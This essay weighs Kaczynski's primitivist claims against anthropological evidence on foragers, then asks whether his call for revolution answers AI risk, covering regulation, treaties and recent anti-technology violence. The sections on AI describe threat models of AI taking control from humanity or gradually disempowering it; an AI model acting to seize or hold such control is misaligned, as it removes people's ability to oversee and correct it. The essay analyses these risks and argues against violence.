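Kaczynski had a better argument against the claim that prehistoric foragers, who lived on richer land, must have worked less than those of today. He wrote that where food was so plentiful that people could live on three hours' work a day, they would have had no need to move, so they would have settled down, stored wealth and developed social ranks, as the peoples of the Northwest Coast of North America did. If he was right, the foragers who worked least were also the least likely to be equal. The Northwest Coast is a real example, but he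 did not show that abundance always has this result.

Kaczynski did not count long hours against foraging. In line with his idea of the power process, he believed that foragers had better working lives than modern employees, and he saw the primitivists' concern with leisure as a sign that they still held civilized values. The writer Darren Allen, in *The Woods*, replied that much of Kaczynski's supposed debunking is a celebration of primitive life. There is some truth in this, since in his closing pages Kaczynski called civilization "a great disaster" and agreed that a revolution against it was necessary. He attacked the primitivists' myth because he thought it drew dreamers, who would be useless in a revolution.

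### Whether the San were really foragers

Bookchin's more radical objection to the Dobe evidence came from the anthropologist Edwin Wilmsen, who argued in 1989 that the San had a long history of herding and trade, and that they looked like foragers only because more powerful peoples and colonial governments had pushed them into an underclass. If so, Lee had studied rural poverty and mistaken it for an ancient way of life.

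Lee (1992), in *Art, Science, or Politics?*, answered that he had never presented the San as untouched. In 1965 he had written that about 80 percent of them were herders, farmers, servants or other dependents of their neighbors. By 1976 he had added that most Dobe men had herded cattle at some point and about a fifth of the young men were herding at any one time. But he held that the Dobe !Kung lived outside the main trade routes and had kept their own language, kinship and rituals. In his view, later visitors saw a ruined society and assumed it had always been that way. A motor vehicle reached Dobe every four to six weeks in 1963 and 1964, and every four to six hours in 1987.

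Lee also argued that no chiefdom in what is now northwestern Botswana had the power to subjugate the Dobe !Kung before the late nineteenth century. Their elders remembered Europeans arriving first, in the 1870s, and African herders after them. Such oral history is good evidence about the nineteenth century but poor evidence about the first millennium, when Wilmsen thought the process began. Lee was also defending his own fieldwork. Still, people can trade with herders, and even work for them, while still living mainly by foraging, and Lee had watched the Dobe !Kung do so.

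Bookchin's use of Wilmsen therefore fails as an argument that the Dobe !Kung were not genuine foragers, but it works against Werbe and Zerzan, who used living foragers as evidence about the Stone Age. The !Kung had metal and had probably traded with farmers and herders for some two thousand years. Lee himself wrote that the field had moved away from treating such peoples mainly as a guide to human evolution. In *The Lifeways of Hunter-Gatherers*, Kelly (2013) also rejected the idea that foragers belong to any single type, whether Stone Age relics, an affluent society or a downtrodden proletariat.

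### How long they lived

Konner thought it strange to call the !Kung affluent when half their children died and life expectancy at birth was about 30. Life expectancy at birth is an average over everyone born, so deaths in early childhood pull it down sharply, and a figure of 30 does not mean that adults died at 30. If 45 percent of people die at an average age of 3 and the rest at an average age of 60, the mean is 0.45 × 3 + 0.55 × 60, or about 34, although few people need die near that age.

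In *Longevity Among Hunter-Gatherers* (2007), Michael Gurven and Hillard Kaplan compared several forager populations. About 57 percent of children reached 15, and 64 percent of those reached 45. The most common age at death among adults was about 72. Bookchin had written in 1995 that few prehistoric people lived past 50. Nobody can count prehistoric deaths in the same way, but his claim is false of the foragers anthropologists have studied.

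However, many foragers' children died young. Anthony Volk and Jeremy Atkinson (2013) surveyed infant and child deaths and found that about a quarter of foragers' infants died in their first year and nearly half of their children died before adulthood. The rates were similar in farming societies before modern medicine. Worldwide today, about 4 percent of children die before age five.

Zerzan's claim that farming damaged health therefore has some support, but only when foragers are compared with early farmers. Mark Cohen, whose 1989 history of health David Kaplan cited, rejected the picture of foragers as affluent but judged them better off than the farmers who came after them. He made an exception for twentieth-century industrial societies. Anyone who wants to give up industry as well as farming has to compare foragers with people who have vaccines and clean water, and who lose far fewer of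 their children.

### Women, violence and rank

Zerzan's claim that hunter-gatherer men and women were equal has held up worst. He cited Colin Turnbull's books on the Mbuti. Kaczynski pointed out that Turnbull described Mbuti women as in no way inferior to men but also recorded husbands beating their wives. Among the !Kung, girls in their early teens had to marry much older men, and one woman remembered running away "again and again". Some Australian Aboriginal men beat or speared young wives who fled. Siriono men dominated women but never beat their wives, and the women had the same sexual freedom as the men.

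Kaczynski acknowledged that he was choosing unflattering cases, and some of his sources are old and secondhand. He also admitted that contact with outsiders might have changed how these men behaved. But he argued that this did not help the primitivists. If reports of recent foragers are unusable, nobody knows how prehistoric men treated women, and if they are usable, they show male dominance in many places. When he asked Zerzan for evidence, Zerzan sent him a few general statements, one of which was only that the "potential" for equality was perhaps greatest among foragers.

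Two smaller claims in *Future Primitive* are false. Zerzan wrote that foraging women gave birth without difficulty or pain, but Elizabeth Marshall Thomas, whose book he also cited, described Bushman women in labor biting their hands until they bled. He also repeated a claim that the Mbuti abhorred violence and never acted it out, but Turnbull saw them act violently and mentioned a woman who lost three teeth in a fight over a man. Zerzan opened the essay by quoting, with approval, two archaeologists who wanted to reinterpret the past "in the service of social reconstruction". Kaczynski took this as an invitation to slant the evidence. Zerzan did leave out awkward passages from books he used, though the quotation alone does not prove that he slanted the evidence.

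Foragers differed greatly in how often they killed one another. Killing was common among the Inuit with whom the French traveler Gontran de Poncins lived around 1940, and almost unknown among the Siriono. Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg (2013) examined 148 lethal events in 21 societies of mobile foragers and found that in more than half, the killer acted alone. Most arose from personal quarrels, family disputes, executions within a group or accidents, and nearly half took place in a single society, the Tiwi of northern Australia. These results count equally against the idea that mobile foragers were constantly at war and the idea that they were peaceful.

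The primitivists' best-supported claim is that many mobile foragers had little inequality of wealth and no rulers. Even Kaczynski largely agreed, though he noted that some Australian and Tasmanian groups had powerful chiefs. But foragers had to work to maintain this equality. The Mbuti ridiculed or shunned anyone who tried to take charge, and the !Kung constantly pestered one another for gifts. Lee described the result as a ceiling on wealth and power and a floor below which nobody could sink. Old !Kung people received care as a right, even if they had no children. Kaplan considered the pressure to share a tyranny of its own, and one old man asked Lee for a blanket because he was tired of giving everything away.

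Lee also pointed out that some gardeners and herders limit wealth and power in the same way, while some foragers of the Northwest Coast kept slaves. Neither fact fits Zerzan's account, in which domination follows from the domestication of plants and animals. Farming made large states possible, since no people has fed one by foraging, but many farming peoples had no kings.

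## Kaczynski's revolution as an answer to dangerous AI

Kaczynski's case for revolution depends on where he thought technology was heading, not on foragers having lived well. In paragraphs 171 to 178 of the manifesto, he imagined that computer scientists had built machines that did everything better than people. Many people who would never give up electricity now worry about AI risk, the danger that advanced AI kills people on a vast scale or takes control from humanity. If they are right, there might be a case for his revolution that doesn't rest on his ideas about freedom.

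### Two outcomes for a world of intelligent machines

Kaczynski thought such machines would either make their own decisions or stay under human control. He declined to guess how machines that made their own decisions would behave, and wrote only that humanity would be at their mercy. He expected people to become dependent on machines gradually, without machines seizing power or people surrendering it on purpose. People would let machines make more and more decisions because the machines made better ones, until nobody could understand the decisions that kept society running. By then, switching the machines off "would amount to suicide" (paragraph 173).

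If people kept control of AI, Kaczynski expected that a tiny elite would hold it and would no longer need anyone else's work. A ruthless elite might exterminate the rest of humanity, while a humane one might lower the birth rate until the rest died out, or keep them comfortable, with wholesome hobbies and treatment for the discontented. If the attempt to develop AI failed, he thought workers would have to become ever more docile and specialized.

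Kaczynski's argument about drift has held up well. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, similarly argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them, even if no machine rebels. Kaczynski's argument about elites is weaker because he assumed that people without work would also have no political power. Retired people do no paid work and still swing elections, though nobody knows whether they would keep that influence in a country where no one worked.

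One of Kaczynski's letters went viral in November 2026, after the AI model Claude solved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. According to *Ted Kaczynski's deadly rationalism* (Sagar, 2026), readers shared the letter because it predicted that AI would end human-centered mathematics. Kaczynski considered science largely a surrogate activity, so he could hardly have counted that loss among the worst.

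Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, first read part of the manifesto's passage on machines in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, which named Kaczynski as the writer only on the next page. One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured a friend of Joy's. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and "criminally insane" but admitted that he "saw some merit in the reasoning". Joy proposed that scientists give up the most dangerous lines of research, but he wanted to keep the rest of modern technology. He cited the American decision to abandon biological weapons as a precedent.

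### Why Kaczynski expected restraint to fail

Kaczynski's *Anti-Tech Revolution* (2016), which he wrote in prison, contains an answer to proposals like Joy's. He used the term self-propagating system for any group or organization that tends to promote its own survival and spread, such as a nation, a corporation or a political party. He argued that natural selection works on these groups as it does on animals. In his view, those that take every short-term advantage outgrow those that hold back, and the cautious ones eventually disappear.

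Kaczynski asked readers to imagine small rival kingdoms in a forest. A kingdom that clears more land grows more food and can raise a larger army, so it conquers any neighbor that spares its trees. The reckless kingdoms take over the region, cut down the forest and collapse together. Similarly, he thought, a country that limits itself to renewable energy leaves more oil and coal for its rivals. An AI company that spends six months testing a model gives its competitors that time to catch up.

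The kingdoms ruin themselves because nobody can make all of them stop at once. A factory that dumps waste in a river also saves money, but courts can punish it, so more careful factories stay in business. Kaczynski's argument is therefore strongest when applied to countries, because no court has that kind of power over them. Even there it has exceptions, such as ozone depletion, which he listed in 1995 among the problems whose outcome nobody knew. Governments had already agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to phase out the chemicals responsible, and they have since eliminated almost 99 percent of them. But manufacturers had affordable substitutes, and a country that gave up advanced AI would have nothing comparable to use instead.

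### Moen's criticism of the ethics

The philosopher Moen (2018), in *The Unabomber's Ethics*, accepted much of this. He agreed that nobody can foresee the effects of new technology, and that groups that decline to use it lose ground to groups that adopt it. He pointed out that Nick Bostrom and Julian Savulescu, two philosophers who favor using technology to enhance human beings, have similar worries. But he rejected the values that lead Kaczynski from these worries to revolution.

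Kaczynski conceded in paragraph 69 that "primitive man" is powerless against disease, but added that such a man can accept the risk stoically. Moen asked why an office worker can't be equally stoic about bureaucracy. Kaczynski's reason was that disease is nobody's fault, whereas the harms of technology are imposed on people. Moen replied that this matters for assigning blame but not for comparing how well people live. He found the same double standard throughout Kaczynski's case, which worried about failing power plants but not failing rains, and about oppression by officials but not by one's own tribe.

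Moen also accused Kaczynski of leaving out everything technology has done for people. Average life expectancy has more than doubled since the late eighteenth century, thanks to things like sewers, vaccines and artificial fertilizer, and Moen also counted reading glasses and pianos among technology's benefits. The accusation is slightly too strong, since the manifesto's first paragraph admits that people in "advanced" countries live much longer, though Kaczynski gave this almost no weight afterward.

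Kaczynski has a better defense than Moen acknowledged. He cared above all about freedom, and many liberal philosophers, including Isaiah Berlin, have held that only other people can take away a person's freedom. On that view, a drought can leave a farmer hungry but not unfree, and Kaczynski's distinction is ordinary. But the distinction doesn't show that a child's death from diphtheria counts for little, which he needs to show to justify asking billions of people to give up vaccines. He also set a standard for freedom that no industrial society could meet. He admitted that the law lets people live in the wild, as he had done himself, but held that this opportunity is worthless because society grants it.

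Moen also complained that Kaczynski allowed only two futures for industrial society, human extinction or something like Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, and gave no argument for ruling out others. This is a little unfair, because Kaczynski wrote in paragraph 177 that his scenarios did not exhaust the possibilities. But he also said there that he could envision no plausible scenario "any more palatable", and he offered little support for that either. Bostrom and Savulescu think technology could also bring longer and safer lives.

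Kaczynski insisted in 2016 that no society can predict its own behavior for long. Moen found this hard to reconcile with a plan in which a small group exploits a crisis, brings down the American economy and sets off revolutions everywhere else. Kaczynski could answer that destroying a society is easier to foresee than designing one. He noted in paragraph 182 that the French and Russian revolutionaries failed to build what they wanted but did destroy the old order. That would defend his prediction of the collapse, but not his forecast of what industrial society will become in 40 to 100 years or his confidence that industry would not return for centuries.

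Moen suspected that Kaczynski didn't need to believe the plan would work. If industrial life contains almost nothing of value, people have little to lose by attacking it. Moen compared this to trying to escape from a concentration camp, which is worth attempting however bad the odds.

Moen challenged Kaczynski's admirers to defend such values openly or to reach the same conclusion without them. AI risk seems to offer a way to reach it without them, since someone who values vaccines and pianos might still prefer a world of villages to one in which AI has killed everyone. But justifying a shutdown this way would require great confidence that AI would otherwise kill everyone. Farming as practiced in 1800 could feed about one in eight of the people now alive. If we count only people now alive, and a shutdown removed the danger completely, it would save lives only if AI otherwise had more than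 a seven in eight chance of killing everyone. If AI still had an even chance of killing everyone after the shutdown, the threshold would rise to 15 in 16. If the shutdown lasts, counting future generations lowers the threshold a great deal, because extinction would prevent all of them from living.

### Whether a collapse would stop AI

If industrial society collapsed in only some countries, the others could keep developing AI. Kaczynski saw the general problem and wrote in paragraph 195 that revolutionaries should attack the industrial system everywhere at once. He admitted that they might fail and leave dictators in charge of it, but he thought the risk worth taking. To him a democratic industrial society was only slightly better than a dictatorial one, and dictators might run it so badly that it broke down. People who fear AI can't accept failure so easily, because one surviving industrial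 power could go on building the systems they fear after the countries that might have restrained it had collapsed.

The best argument for his remedy is that AI depends on large organizations more than almost any other technology does. Most advanced chips come from Taiwan, and a single Dutch company makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Kaczynski suggested that revolutionaries should favor free trade, so that a breakdown in one major country would spread to the rest. AI development might then stop early in a collapse, long before people stopped using tractors.

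But if AI depends on so few factories, governments could restrict those factories and leave the fertilizer plants running. Kaczynski would have answered, as he did about medicine, that people can't keep one part of modern technology without the rest. Even if medicine depends on many other industries, people could keep it without the most advanced AI, which hospitals didn't have until a few years ago.

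A harder problem is making the revolution last. Kaczynski thought it would take centuries to rebuild industry, and saw "no use in worrying" about what people might do 500 or 1,000 years from now (paragraph 212). That may be enough for someone who wants several centuries of freedom, but it only postpones the danger from AI. He also doubted that anyone would want to rebuild, since he thought enthusiasm for progress was peculiar to modern times. But his own theory of competition suggests that some people would rebuild even without that enthusiasm, because a group of villages that began making engines and rifles again could conquer its neighbors.

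To prevent this, Moen wrote, the revolutionaries would have to burn every advanced library, destroy every computer that held Wikipedia or scientific articles, and imprison, brainwash or kill everyone with an advanced scientific education. They would have to do it in every country. They would also be using modern technology to win, and Kaczynski expected them to give it up afterward. By his theory, any faction that kept its radios and trucks would defeat the factions that didn't.

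The plan is also slow. Kaczynski told revolutionaries to stay out of power until the system was in deep trouble and to have as many children as they could so that the next generation would include more of them. That advice is of little use to anyone who expects dangerous AI within ten years.

### Narrower limits on AI

Opponents of technology can reply that regulation will fail too, and for the same reason. Any country or company that slows down will lose to one that doesn't, so the rules will be weak, or somebody will break them. Joy's precedent gives them some support, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then ran a huge secret program to make them.

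Kaczynski's theory, read strictly, does not predict that a company in a fierce race will hold back a product, but OpenAI did so in 2026. Reuters reported that September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had dropped the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. However, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and it kept developing more capable models in the meantime. Kaczynski's claim is about which companies survive over many years, so one delay of a few weeks can't settle it either way.

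Laws could bind every company in a country. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would pause advanced AI development and outlaw both AI far more capable than people and systems with certain "precursor" traits. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, published in the magazine *Reason* that November, objected that the bill covers much more than its name suggests. Even a well-drafted American law would leave Chinese companies free to continue, so Kaczynski's objection applies fully to it unless other countries pass similar laws.

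On November 30, 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In the announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, his office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Such an agreement would have to address both of Kaczynski's outcomes. An official who approves every machine's decision without understanding it has only nominal control, which is the drift he described. The agreement would also have to settle which humans keep control.

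No one has shown that any of these measures can hold against competition for long, but they are still a better option than revolution. A treaty on AI needs the few governments that host the largest data centers to agree and to check on one another, while Kaczynski's plan needs every industrial government to fall at about the same time and none to recover. A failed treaty would leave people roughly where they started, with time lost, but if the revolution half succeeds, billions may starve and somebody may build the AI anyway. Moen likewise judged international cooperation and research on existential risks far more promising than revolution, though he admitted that their feasibility is hard to estimate.

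### Violence

None of the three people Kaczynski killed was building an intelligent machine. Someone who attacks others to prevent a catastrophe has to be right about the catastrophe, the victims' part in it and the effect of the attack, and nobody else checks the reasoning first. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, made a related argument in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008). He thought evolution had made people good at persuading themselves that they should seize power or break moral rules for everyone's benefit, so a person who reaches that conclusion should distrust it, even if the reasoning looks sound.

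Writers on AI safety also argue that violence would make the danger worse. Thousands of researchers on several continents develop AI, backed by rich companies and governments, so an attack would not stop the work. It would give companies a reason to shut out critics and outside auditors, and governments a reason to treat a policy dispute as a security matter. Employees with doubts would keep quiet. China's government would probably stop talking to any movement it associated with attacks, and the treaties that most of these writers want are impossible without China. One objection is that radical environmentalists have committed sabotage without doing much harm to mainstream climate activism. That may be so, but the movement against dangerous AI is smaller and depends more on being heard by the companies it criticizes.

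In April 2026 someone firebombed the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The accused pleaded not guilty. In *A Silent Escalation*, Lubrano (2026) discussed the firebombing and attacks on data centers as part of a rise in anti-technology violence. Anti-technology violence is a broad category, and hostility to an AI company doesn't make someone a primitivist or a follower of Kaczynski. The National (2026) reported that experts find recent attackers harder to classify than the eco-fascists, eco-extremists and anarchists of earlier waves. In *Beyond Misuse*, Veilleux-Lepage (2026) argued that researchers should study AI as a source of grievance as well as a tool for terrorists.

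Fear of technology seems to go along with approval of violence. GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) quoted a study of American adults that found "a robust association between technological fear and support for political violence". This doesn't show that one causes the other, because people who distrust every large institution may be more inclined to both. People who approve of violence in a survey also don't usually commit any. When researchers at Ohio State University had an AI interviewer ask people what they meant by their survey answers, many had understood "use of force" as legal action or removing a president. Their work was not about technology, but the same misunderstanding could inflate measured support for violence in any survey that uses such terms.

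Some critics nevertheless blame the people who warn about AI. Abrams, a research fellow who studies extremism, wrote that AI leaders must be open about the risks but should avoid "doomerism", because frightening rhetoric could lead to more attacks. Sagar connected Kaczynski's thinking with rationalism, the movement that produced much of the writing on AI risk, and warned against any worldview "only a few premises away from that of the Unabomber". Such critics can cite a 2023 article in *Time*, in which Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike to enforce a ban.

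However, a person can believe that AI may kill everyone and still reject Kaczynski's other premises: that industrial life is worthless, that only collapse can help, and that a private citizen may kill to bring it about. Yudkowsky was describing strikes by states to enforce an international agreement. Such a strike could start a war, which is a serious objection to his proposal, but it still differs from a bombing by a private citizen. Abrams's advice also poses a difficulty for anyone who sincerely thinks extinction is likely, because they can avoid exaggeration and condemn violence but cannot make the forecast sound mild without misleading people.

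Treating warnings about AI as extremism also does harm. The Lowy Institute described campaigns such as Pause AI and Stop AI as expressions of real public concern. It distinguished them from a group called Anti-Tech Revolution, which wants to dismantle the whole technological system, though by legal and nonviolent means. Lubrano cautioned against handling legitimate concerns as security threats. An article in Tech Policy Press attributed the violence partly to opposition to AI infrastructure and the blurred line between technology companies and government. It objected that American police had begun to monitor local opponents instead of taking their concerns seriously. If police monitor people who object to a data center at a public meeting, those people have less reason to believe that lawful opposition works.
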